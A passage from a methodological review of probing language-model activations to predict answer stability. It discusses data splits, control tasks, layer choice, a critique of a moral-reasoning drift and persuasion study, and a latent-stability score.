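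The size of the error varies. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports an accuracy of 24% at one layer when paired examples could fall on both sides of the split, and 56% when each pair stayed on one side. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which tests probes for errors in reasoning, found that the two kinds of split gave AUROCs within 0.003 of each other for all five models. A researcher cannot know in advance which case applies, and grouping the questions takes little effort.

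*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) keeps all questions about the same person on one side of the train/test split, because they share wording and facts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out one type of scenario at a time, such as every story set in a company. It also analyses the Chinese and English versions separately, so that a translation of a test item cannot appear in the training data. Holding out wider groups supports wider claims, because a probe that works on new questions about people in its training data may fail on questions about other people. Kirin recommends checking that no group appears on both sides of the split.

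### Compare the score with control tasks and baselines

A probe can also score well because of what it learns in its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests whether probes for parts of speech read grammar from the activations or memorise which words are nouns. Its control task gives every word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a verb. These labels don't follow grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

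For example, suppose there are two equally common labels and 90% of the words in the test text also appeared in training. On the control task, a probe that memorises every training word gets those 90% right and guesses half of the rest correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. If it scores 97% on the real task, its selectivity is 2 points, and memorising could explain nearly all of its success. A probe that scores 96% on the real task and 65% on the control task has a selectivity of 31 points, so its score is much better evidence about the activations.

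Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast in ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still presents selectivity as the way to put probe accuracy in context.

Low selectivity can come from the activations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.5% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests in the paper had suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for the control task, since they contain the identity of the word, which helps with any label that depends only on the word.

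The original control task needs to be changed for a stability study. If each question has a random label and all its versions are in the same split, nothing in the training data predicts the labels of the test questions, so control accuracy will be about 50% whatever the probe has memorised. The random labels need to depend on something that recurs across questions, such as the topic, the template or the position of the token.

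Mehrafarin and Konstas controlled for token position, because activations from early in the reasoning produced correct answers more often, and a probe might have detected only how early a token came. They trained control probes on real labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. For Llama, the control probes had an average AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.84 for the real ones, so position explained little of the real probes' performance.

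A simpler baseline shuffles the labels across the whole dataset. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times, retrains the probe each time and averages the scores. The average estimates the score the procedure would give if the labels were unrelated to the model's activations, provided each repeat redoes every step, including the choice of layer. In a stability study, labels should be shuffled between questions, with all rewordings of a question keeping the same label.

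Probing an untrained network shows how much of a probe's score depends on what the model learned in training. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into a network with random weights and probed the result for parts of speech. Accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first layer. Most of the first layer's accuracy therefore required no knowledge of how words combine in sentences.

### Why the best layer is not a location

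Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the most accurate one as the place where the model represents the property. Chance alone can produce such a peak. A probe that guesses has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points on 200 test questions. If 32 layers gave independent scores, the best of them would average about 57%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so chance raises the best score by less than this. Researchers can remove this inflation by choosing the layer on validation data and scoring it on test data, but another sample of questions might still favour a different layer.

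Probes can also perform almost equally well at nearby layers. In Qwen, Mehrafarin and Konstas found average AUROCs of 0.795, 0.796 and 0.794 at layers 23, 25 and 27. When they rotated the activation before the answer at these layers towards the average of those that had led to correct answers, the model's accuracy became 76%, 82% and 85%, respectively. The probe scores did not predict this 9-point difference.

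A probe's accuracy may also peak at the layer where memorising is easiest. In ELMo, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. They suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe used this identity to guess the part of speech.

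Even a clear and reliable peak would not show where the model computes the property. Information that layer 10 adds to the residual stream may still be present at layer 20, and may be easier to read there if the layers in between have amplified it.

Mistakes in preparing the text can also shift the result. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports that the chosen layer in Mistral-7B changed after fixing an error that had inserted the beginning-of-text marker twice. In the second version of Kirin's paper, the software cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differed. This left 8% of the test pairs with identical inputs and lowered the main probe's accuracy by about four points. It helps to check exactly what text the model received before interpreting any difference between layers.

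A study can reasonably use validation data to choose one layer for its main analysis and also report the scores for all layers. A probe can read the property at the chosen layer, which is enough to test whether the pattern is associated with stability.

### Readable information can stay the same while answers change

Which token a probe reads can matter more than which layer it reads. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) compared probes at the tokens of a text a model was judging with probes at the tokens of the model's answer. In five yes/no tasks with 5,000 items each, the model judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it contained a stereotype, whether its reasoning made sense, whether it fitted common knowledge, or whether the last sentence of a short story agreed with the events before it. The main experiments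 used Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Waldis and colleagues presented each item in three prompts, with the instruction before the text, after the text, or replaced by four solved examples. At every layer, they trained linear probes to predict the correct judgment from the average activation over either the text tokens or the answer tokens. The model processes tokens from left to right, so an instruction placed after the text cannot affect the text's activations. Comparing the prompts therefore shows how much an instruction changes the model's encoding of the text.

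Probe accuracy at the text tokens varied by at most 0.7 points in either direction across the prompts, compared with 2.2 points at the answer tokens. The model's average accuracy was also fairly steady, between about 63% and 66%, but its individual answers often changed. It gave the same answer under both prompts with instructions on 77% of items, and under all three prompts on only 48%. A stable internal pattern therefore need not come with stable outputs, since the probe could read the correct judgment from the text about equally well under every prompt, while the answers to about half of the items depended on the prompt.

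Waldis and colleagues then tested whether probe accuracy rose and fell with the model's accuracy across models, tasks and prompts. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of settings:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$\tau$ was −0.15 for the text tokens and 0.62 for the answer tokens. A value of 0.62 means that, ignoring ties, in 81% of pairs of settings the one with higher probe accuracy also had higher model accuracy.

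The −0.15 compares averages over thousands of items. For individual items, the probes at the text tokens did have some relation to the model's behaviour:

| Task | $\tau$ at text tokens | $\tau$ at answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Grammar | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Short stories | 0.15 | 0.22 |

A stability study usually compares questions, so these figures are more relevant to it than the −0.15. The answer tokens are better by these figures in every task, but that doesn't justify ignoring the text tokens.

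At least part of the answer tokens' advantage probably comes from their closeness to the output. In a transformer, the activation at a token starts from that token's own vector, so a probe at the word "yes" can detect the word itself. A probe that did only this would match the model's accuracy in every setting where the model beats guessing, and its $\tau$ would be 1, but it would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers. Waldis and colleagues found that agreement between the answer-token probes and the model's behaviour was highest in the early layers and then declined, which fits this explanation. Reading at the last token of the prompt avoids this problem because the answer has not yet appeared. The activation there may still encode the answer the model is about to give, so the comparison with output probabilities is still needed.

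To test what the instruction does, Waldis and colleagues blocked attention, which lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens. Blocking it only between the instruction and the text lowered the model's accuracy by 4.0 points and probe accuracy at the text tokens by 0.8. Blocking it between the instruction and everything after it lowered the model's accuracy by 58.0 points, but lowered probe accuracy by only 0.8 points at the text tokens and 3.0 at the answer tokens.

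The model evidently needs the instruction far more when it answers than when it reads the text. But the 58-point drop overstates how much information about the task was lost. It takes accuracy from about 66% to about 8%, whereas guessing "yes" or "no" would score about 50%. Most replies were therefore probably not in the required format, because the blocked text included the instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this confound and treat the drop as an upper bound. The experiment also does not show that the pattern at the answer tokens controls the answer, because it blocked the instruction rather than removing the pattern. The pattern remained almost as readable as before, even though accuracy fell sharply.

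An instruction that reversed the answer labels, so that "no" meant acceptable, led to a similar result without blocking anything. It lowered the model's accuracy by 20.9 points but had only a minor effect on the probes at either position.

The averages also combine tasks with different results. Blocking attention only from the instruction to the text lowered accuracy by 13 points on grammar and raised it by 6 points on the short stories. The contrast between text and answer tokens held in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

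### Comparing models is different from comparing questions

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models whose activations reveal more about syntax also do better on grammar tests. They trained probes on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters to reconstruct a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", for example, one link joins "prints" to "aggravate". A probe's score is the share of links it gets right.

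Agarwal and colleagues used three linear probes. The structural probe learns the distances between words in a sentence's syntax tree, the orthogonal probe is a variant of it that is less prone to memorising, and the head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on. They trained the probes and selected layers on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences. They tested grammar with BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical detail, such as "aggravate" and "aggravates", and a model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

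Each model supplied one data point for a regression

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is its accuracy on BLiMP and $x_1$ is the probe's score on BLiMP's grammatical sentences. None of the three probes predicted accuracy reliably:

| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
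| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means a model whose probe scored 10 points higher was on average 1.3 points more accurate. Adjusted $R^2$ estimates how much of the variation between models the probe explains, and can fall slightly below zero when the probe explains none of it.

Agarwal and colleagues also ran separate regressions for BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant results were for agreement between words such as "himself" and the nouns they refer to, where the structural and orthogonal probes had adjusted $R^2$ values of 0.27 and 0.36. Most models already scored above 93% on this phenomenon, which left little variation to explain. A control probe, trained to recover similarities in word meaning rather than syntax, also predicted accuracy on irregular word forms with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.30. An isolated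 correlation between a probe and a grammar test is therefore weak evidence that the model's syntax explains its performance.

A moderate correlation is still possible despite the overall result. The structural probe's figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.57 for 32 models. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several of the models belong to the same families. The data rule out a very strong correlation across models of this kind, and they don't support ranking models by their probe scores.

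A null result across models also leaves open what happens within each one. Suppose the probe parses 80% of sentences correctly in model A and 60% in model B:

| Model | Accuracy, correct parse | Accuracy, incorrect parse | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| B | 96% | 66% | 84% |

In both models, accuracy is 30 points higher on sentences the probe parses correctly. But the models have the same overall accuracy, so comparing them would suggest that the parse is irrelevant. Conversely, if larger models have better probe scores and better grammar, scores and grammar will correlate across models even if they are unrelated within each model.

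Agarwal and colleagues therefore also looked within individual models, and again found little connection between the probe's success and the model's. For four difficult sets of sentence pairs, they checked whether the probe recovered the link most relevant to the test, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40 to 60% of pairs. The expected figure would be 50% if the probe found the link in half of the sentences and its success were unrelated to the model's.

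They also compared probe scores for the pairs each model got right and wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores on the pairs they got right. This comparison is more relevant to a stability study than the regression across models, although it concerns correctness rather than stability. High accuracy also limits the comparison, because a model that gets 95% of 1,000 pairs right gets only 50 wrong.

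A model can depend on a pattern that probes read equally well whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that their negative finding "preempts" the question of whether models use the structures that probes find.

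## Compare stable and unstable cases

Once every case has a stability score, the simplest analysis is to split the cases into stable and unstable groups and check whether the groups differ. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) did this for moral questions in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. They trained probes, tested whether models gave way to persuasion, and steered the models' activations. A second version of the paper, from October 2026, corrects several errors in the original. The study contains almost all the evidence needed to connect an internal pattern to stable output, but does not quite establish that connection.

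### From a moral judgment to a drift rate

Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B 1,200 scenarios from three collections of moral questions. Each model had to reason in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from several perspectives, and combine these considerations into a judgment. The four steps of one response form a trajectory.

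The researchers wanted to know which ethical theory each step relied on. They used five:

- Kantian deontology asks whether an act follows rules that everyone could adopt, and whether it treats people as ends in themselves.
- Benthamite act utilitarianism adds up the good and bad effects on everyone involved.
- Aristotelian virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do.
- Scanlonian contractualism asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind the act.
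- Gauthierian contractarianism looks for rules that self-interested people would agree to in a bargain.

Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each step and divided 100 points among these frameworks. The framework with the most points is the step's dominant framework, $f_t$. The framework drift rate is the share of the three transitions at which it changes:

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}[f_t \neq f_{t+1}]$$

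In one scenario, someone asks for chocolate from the pantry, and the other person's excuse for not fetching it is that the chocolate is Hershey's. Qwen's reasoning about this excuse received the following points:

| Step | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Contractualism | Contractarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 35 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
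| 4 | 15 | 35 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Contractualism leads at steps 1 and 3 and utilitarianism at step 4, while step 2 is a five-way tie. If step 2 is counted as deontology, the leading framework changes at every transition and the drift rate is 1. If it is counted as contractualism, the framework changes only at the last transition and the rate is 1/3. Huang and colleagues present this trajectory as an example of instability, so they must have counted step 2 as something other than contractualism.

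Close calls like this are probably common, because the framework with the highest average score at each step had only 24 to 29 points, and an even split would give each framework 20. The labels still vary with content, however. In all three models, scenarios written to test deontology most often ended in deontology, and scenarios about virtues most often ended in virtue ethics.

Average drift rates were between 0.55 and 0.58, and 16 to 18% of trajectories kept one dominant framework throughout. The drift rate describes the reasoning within a single response. It does not measure output stability, because a model can switch frameworks three times in a response and still give the same verdict every time someone asks.

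A low drift rate also does not mean a better answer. GPT-5 was right on 73.6% of its fully consistent trajectories and 66.9% of those that changed framework at every transition. This 6.7-point gap arose entirely because a larger share of the consistent trajectories came from the collection where GPT-5 was almost always right. Within the three collections, the differences were +0.2, 0.0 and −4.0 points.

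### What the probes could read

For Llama and Qwen, whose activations are open to inspection, Huang and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each reasoning step. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict how GPT-OSS-120B had divided its 100 points. Because the target was a division rather than a single label, they scored the probes by KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(y\,\Vert\,\hat{y}) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} y_k \log\frac{y_k}{\hat{y}_k}$$

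Here $y_k$ is the share of points that framework $k$ received and $\hat{y}_k$ is the probe's prediction of that share. The divergence is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as the two distributions differ more. The baseline predicted the average division of points for that step in the training data, regardless of the activation.

Llama's best probe was at layer 63 of 81, with an average divergence of 0.123, compared with 0.159 for the baseline. Qwen's was at layer 17, with 0.137 compared with 0.165. These are improvements of 22.2% and 16.8%, calculated before rounding. The information is therefore decodable, but most of the baseline's error remains.

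The two layer numbers suggest that Llama forms its moral reasoning late and Qwen early, but the evidence is thin because many other layers in each model were almost as good. The probes also failed to transfer. When Huang and colleagues applied each model's probes to the other model, the divergence was 0.182 even with the best layer chosen in each direction, which was worse than the baseline's. They originally took the transfer results as a sign of partly universal moral representations, but dropped that claim in the revised version.

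By the last token of a step, the model has already written the sentences that GPT-OSS-120B would label, so a probe might detect little more than a recent mention of duties or consequences. Such a probe would be accurate but would add nothing to what a reader could see in the response.

### The persuasion test

To measure output stability, Huang and colleagues took 40 trajectories from Llama and Qwen. For each model, ten trajectories kept one dominant framework and ten drifted. The researchers made three separate attempts per trajectory to change the model's judgment: an argument from consequences, an appeal to expert authority and an emotional appeal. After each of the 120 attempts, the model gave an updated judgment and stated whether it had changed.

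| Kind of persuasion | Flips, consistent reasoning | Flips, drifting reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Emotion | 14 of 20 (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Authority | 19 of 20 (95%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| All | 41 of 60 (68.3%) | 53 of 60 (88.3%) |

Drifting trajectories flipped 1.29 times as often, and a chi-square test gave a statistic of 5.94 and a p-value of 0.015.

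Both flip rates are high, partly because a model could report a change when it had only modified its position. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the rates as upper bounds on outright reversals. The protocol lists no matched control in which the model reconsiders without being given an argument. If drifting trajectories flip more often even when the model is simply asked again, persuasion does not explain all of the 20-point difference.

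### Forty trajectories or 120 observations

The p-value of 0.015 was calculated as if the 120 pairs were independent, but each trajectory supplied three of them. If a judgment was a close call, all three attempts may have succeeded for that reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage. When the scores within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the cluster provides only as much information as one observation.

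The correction for repeated answers to one question applies here too. It divides the number of observations by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, which *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* calls the design effect. With $m = 3$ results per trajectory and an assumed correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$, so the 120 pairs carry as much information as 60 independent ones. The chi-square statistic also halves, from 5.94 to 2.97, and the p-value rises to about 0.09. Any correlation above about 0.27 would raise the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05.

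The paper does not report the correlation, so 0.5 is only an assumption, and the breakdown by kind of persuasion suggests that it is too pessimistic. In the consistent group, authority flipped 19 of the 20 trajectories and consequences flipped only 8, so the results for a trajectory must often have differed. The results would be as similar as the counts allow if every trajectory that flipped under a less effective attempt also flipped under the more effective ones. Even then, 8 consistent trajectories would have flipped three times, 6 twice, 5 once and 1 never, which gives a correlation of about 0.15. In the drifting group, the numbers would be 16, 1, 3 and 0, which gives a correlation of about 0.35.

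In this worst case, comparing the number of flips per trajectory gives a p-value of about 0.03 with a t-test, or 0.05 with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the trajectories between the groups. If a trajectory's three results were unrelated to each other, the t-test would give about 0.004. The published 0.015 could therefore be too low or too high, and the results for individual trajectories are needed to tell which.

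Researchers with those results can either reduce each trajectory to one number or resample whole trajectories when estimating the uncertainty, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does with repeated answers to a question. Standard corrections for clustering are less safe here because this study has only 40 clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a common minimum of about 50, below which those corrections tend to understate the uncertainty.

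### Three kinds of persuasion, three chances to find an effect

Only the argument from consequences separated the groups clearly (p = 0.024). Clustering does not affect this result, since each trajectory contributes one observation. But running three tests makes it more likely that at least one will produce a low p-value by chance. The simplest correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.072. Holm's method, one of the two corrections that *evalci* offers, starts with the same step.

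Huang and colleagues suggest that arguments from consequences exploit unsteady reasoning, while appeals to authority and emotion bypass reasoning altogether. This explanation requires the effect of drift to differ between kinds of persuasion. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, a medical statistics tutorial, recommends testing the difference between effects directly. A low p-value for one kind of persuasion and high p-values for the others do not establish that the effects differ.

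The gap between the groups was 40 points for consequences and 15 for emotion, a difference of 25 points. If the two results for a trajectory are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 19 points, so the data are compatible with the two gaps being equal. The authority results aren't informative here because authority changed nearly every judgment in both groups, so drift could not have made a noticeable difference.

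### The comparison does not use the activations

Even if the 20-point difference is real, it connects flips to a drift rate based on labels that GPT-OSS-120B assigned from the text. Nobody sorted the trajectories by probe readings. Anyone could therefore run the same persuasion test on GPT-5, even though its activations are not public.

The study links activations to framework labels and framework labels to flips, but these two associations do not establish that activations predict flips. If one quantity has a correlation of 0.5 with a second, and the second has a correlation of 0.3 with a third, the correlation between the first and the third can be anything from −0.68 to 0.98. The probes may recover a part of the framework labels that is not associated with giving way to persuasion.

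In this study the joint is especially weak, because the drift rate depends on getting a sequence right. Llama's probe identified the dominant framework correctly in 43% of cases at step 1, 48% at step 2, 57% at step 3 and 63% at step 4. If the errors are independent, it would get all four right in only

$$0.427 \times 0.480 \times 0.573 \times 0.627 \approx 0.07$$

or 7% of trajectories. For Qwen the figure is also about 7%. A wrong sequence can still have the right drift rate, so this understates how well the probe would sort trajectories into consistent and drifting. Still, a drift rate calculated from the probes could be very different from the one that defined the groups, and it might predict flips much less well. It might also predict them better, if the activations hold information that the labels miss.

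### Steering in two models

Huang and colleagues also steered the models. They averaged the activations of consistent trajectories in which utilitarianism dominated, subtracted the average for drifting ones, and added the resulting vector while the model generated its reasoning, at layer 63 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen. Then they compared accuracy in the two groups. Gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding:

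| Model | Steering strength | Accuracy, consistent | Accuracy, drifting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0 | 62.3% | 61.0% | +1.3 |
| Llama | 4 | 63.0% | 67.1% | −4.1 |
| Llama | 10 | 64.7% | 64.9% | −0.2 |
| Qwen | 0 | 54.6% | 51.8% | +2.8 |
| Qwen | 4 | 64.8% | 61.3% | +3.5 |
| Qwen | 5 | 62.2% | 58.3% | +4.0 |

Steering removed the advantage of consistent trajectories in Llama and widened it in Qwen, but neither change is strong evidence of an effect. With about 200 trajectories in one group and 300 in the other, each gap between the groups has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so none of the six gaps is clearly different from zero.

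The rows with a strength of 0 are not a proper baseline either. Huang and colleagues quantised the steered models to 4 bits per weight to fit them into memory, but the unsteered results came from unquantised models. Qwen's accuracy rose by about 10 points in both groups at a strength of 4, which may be due to steering or to the different set-up. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise reading only the sign and rough size of the changes in the gap.

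They also tested the steering vectors on the same trajectories they had used to build them, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls circular analysis.

Most importantly, the table measures accuracy, not stability. In the study's one result on steering and flips, drifting trajectories flipped under persuasion more often than consistent ones at every steering strength tested, so steering did not eliminate the difference between the groups. Finding out whether steering made any given judgment harder to flip would require flip rates for the same trajectories with and without steering, on the same quantised model.

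The paper's figures for reduced drift, 6.7% in Llama and 8.9% in Qwen, come from a separate test on stored activations. Huang and colleagues took activations from 30 trajectories at each of 14 layers, added the vector and applied that layer's probe to the result. They did not run the model to carry the changed activations through the later layers to the output. The figures therefore show only that adding a vector changed the probe's reading, which is nearly inevitable. Huang and colleagues describe the figures as upper bounds and note that 6.7% amounts to a change in two steps among the 30 trajectories. They say that only the ordering of early, middle and late layers should be treated as a finding.

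Prompting changed the drift rate far more. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues told the models to use one framework throughout. Average drift fell below 0.08, but accuracy with the step-by-step format dropped from 60.8% to 53.4%. They did not then test whether making the reasoning consistent by instruction also makes the verdict harder to change through persuasion.

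### A consistency score and its rater

The paper also proposes a score called Moral Representation Consistency. Despite the name, it uses no activations, only the framework labels:

$$\text{MRC} = \frac{1}{3}\left[S + (1 - \text{FDR}) + (1 - H)\right]$$

$S$ is the share of steps whose dominant framework is the trajectory's most common one. $H$ measures how evenly the points are spread over the five frameworks, from 0 (one framework gets all the points) to 1 (an even split). If the tie in the Hershey's trajectory goes to deontology, $S$ is 0.5, the drift rate is 1 and $H$ is 0.98, so the score is 0.17. Giving the tie to contractualism raises the score to 0.48.

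To validate the score, Huang and colleagues had a language model rate the coherence of 113 trajectories from 0 to 100. The ratings had a correlation of 0.961 with the score. But the rater was GPT-OSS-120B, which had also produced the framework labels. The researchers showed it the label of each step and told it to give lower ratings to trajectories with more switches. Both the score and the rating were therefore largely counts of switches in the same list of labels, so the correlation could be just as high if every label were wrong.

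The correlations for the separate parts of the score support this. The ratings had a correlation of 0.958 with $S$ and 0.931 with the drift rate, both of which the rater could work out from the labels, but only 0.436 with the spread of points, which the rater never saw. The overall correlation was lower in the original version of the paper, at 0.715, because errors in the data had matched some ratings to the wrong trajectories. Correcting the errors raised the correlation but did not make it a more independent check, and Huang and colleagues now say that it shows consistent use of the labels rather than agreement with what readers perceive as coherent.

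*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns of this kind of circularity, in which the assumptions of the evaluator and the evaluated system reinforce each other. Huang and colleagues took the median of three ratings per trajectory, which reduces random variation but leaves any shared bias in place. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges and found two that gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again (a reliability above 0.95) but were strongly biased by the order of the answers.

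Human ratings could have resolved this circularity, but they barely differed between stable and unstable trajectories. Three annotators with some training in ethics each rated the coherence of 30 trajectories without seeing framework labels. Their average ratings were 81.2 for trajectories with a single framework, 81.3 for those that switched and returned, and 81.2 for those that switched most. The annotators apparently did not find switching incoherent.

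The rating form may explain this result, however. Under its instructions, annotators were supposed to lower their ratings for each switch, but they had to spot the switches from the prose. Only 23 of the 90 ratings fell within the prescribed range, and 35 were exactly 80. Huang and colleagues do not conclude that readers are indifferent to switching, and they recommend a new test that displays the labels and includes a separate question about framework consistency.

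The annotators agreed better with the labels. When they divided 100 points among the frameworks, the average cosine similarity to GPT-OSS-120B's division was 0.859. However, any two divisions that are close to even have a high cosine similarity. An annotator who gave every framework 20 points would have a similarity of 0.92 with the label for step 1 of the Hershey's trajectory. The drift rate depends on which framework gets the most points, so the share of steps on which the annotators and the model agreed on that framework would be more informative. The annotators also judged 94.4% of the transitions between frameworks to be logically justified. Frequent switching may therefore be a normal part of considering a question from several sides, which makes "unstable" a questionable name for it.

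### A design that would close the gap

The study supports the claim that activations in two models contain some information about the ethical content of the reasoning just written. It also gives tentative evidence that, in those models, judgments are easier to change when the reasoning drifts. Huang and colleagues caution that the scenarios are all in English and mostly reflect Western moral traditions, and that other ways of dividing up moral theories might give different results. The study does not test whether the patterns the probes found are associated with stable output.

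A direct test would sort trajectories by their activations. The researcher would train the probe on one set of scenarios, apply it to the initial responses in another, and calculate a drift rate from the probe's predictions before anyone tries to change the model's mind. The researcher would then run the persuasion test, along with a matched control, asking the model to reconsider without giving an argument. People who have not seen the probe's predictions would check whether the verdict had reversed. Comparing the results with text-based drift rates for the same trajectories would show whether the activations add any information.

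Part of this comparison may need no new data. Huang and colleagues stored activations for 500 scenarios in each model. If the 40 trajectories from the persuasion test are among them, and the probes were not trained on those trajectories, a short analysis would be enough to compare probe readings with flips.

That analysis would be too small to settle the question. Detecting a difference between flip rates of 68% and 88% with 80% power requires about 63 independent observations per group. With three attempts per trajectory and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the requirement doubles to 126 pairs, or 42 trajectories, per group, about twice as many as the study had. A weaker correlation would reduce the number. But small studies that find a significant difference tend to overestimate it, and if the true difference were 10 points, the study would need roughly four times as many trajectories.

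## Predict instability on questions the probe has not seen

A difference between the average flip rates of two groups, like the one Huang and colleagues found, is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. To make a forecast, a researcher chooses the layer, direction and cut-off using one set of questions, then predicts which questions in another set will flip. Because the researcher makes these choices beforehand, they cannot be fitted to chance patterns in the new flips. The probe's score also has to predict flips on individual questions, which it may do poorly even when the group averages differ.

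Testing a probe on questions from its training data inflates the result. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on whether a model's first answer was right and followed the probe's score through later turns. On questions where Qwen2.5-7B stayed wrong, the score rose by 0.383 when the training data included those questions and by 0.321 when it did not, so about a sixth of the original rise came from reusing the questions. The original test, which reused them, was even less informative for Mistral and Phi-4, because many probes trained on shuffled labels produced a rise as large as the real probe's.

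### Hold out questions, rewordings and tasks

Splitting the data by question tests only whether the probe works on new questions of a familiar type. Holding out a kind of rewording, for example by training on paraphrases and testing on translations, tests whether the probe detects general fragility or only sensitivity to paraphrase. Holding out a whole task is usually the hardest test, because a probe trained on trivia and tested on maths cannot succeed by recognising trivia topics the model knows poorly.

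These tests can give different results, so a study should report them separately. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) describes a search for components of activations that follow a text's meaning rather than its wording. The standard split tested new rewordings, but from the same groups of related texts used in training. The researchers therefore added tests on unseen groups, on kinds of rewording absent from training, and on rewordings from an independent source. On unseen groups, the components still reconstructed the activations well in all seven models, but they separated meaning from wording less reliably and failed to separate them in one model.

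### Measure how far an activation moves

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) held out kinds of rewording in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* Their benchmark has 2,592 facts from 21 relations, such as a person's native language, and 1,819 maths problems. Each of these 4,411 items has a fixed right answer, an original question, and variants that change the wording, format, surrounding context or language, for a total of 76,766 queries. The main experiments covered 16 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Gemma-3 and Llama families.

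Shi and colleagues measured how far the activation at the last token of the prompt moves when the question changes, rather than training a probe to recognise stable items. Their score, latent state stability, does not use the model's answers or correctness labels.

The score combines several layers, so the activations must first be comparable across layers. For this, Shi and colleagues used the Jacobian lens. As Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, the lens estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. Multiplying an activation $h$ from layer $\ell$ by the resulting matrix $\bar{J}_\ell$ translates it into the final layer's space:

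$$z = \bar{J}_\ell\, h$$

Let $\bar{v}_{i,t}$ be the average of these translated activations over all variants of item $i$ with kind of change $t$, and let $\bar{v}_{i,a}$ be the average for the original question.

A change of language may move the activations of every item in a similar way. To remove this shared shift, Shi and colleagues fit a map $A_t$ that can rotate, rescale and shift the averages, using other items only. What remains is the item's own displacement:

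$$e_{i,t} = A_t(\bar{v}_{i,t}) - \bar{v}_{i,a}$$

They divide its length by $\beta_r$, the median distance between the original questions of different items in the same relation:

$$d_{i,t} = \frac{\lVert e_{i,t} \rVert}{\beta_r}$$

Finally, they take the median of $d_{i,t}$ over the kinds of change and average it over the last quarter of the layers. With $D_i$ as the result, the score is

$$\text{LSS}_i = \frac{1}{1 + D_i}$$

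A score of 1 means the item did not move after the correction. A score of 0.5 means it moved as far as the typical distance between two different items.

As a toy example, suppose there is one layer whose activations have two entries, and the questions ask which country a city is in. Two paraphrases of the question about Marseille give the activations $(6, 1)$ and $(4, 3)$, which average $(5, 2)$.

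| City | Original question | Average of paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Marseille | (0, 0) | (5, 2) |
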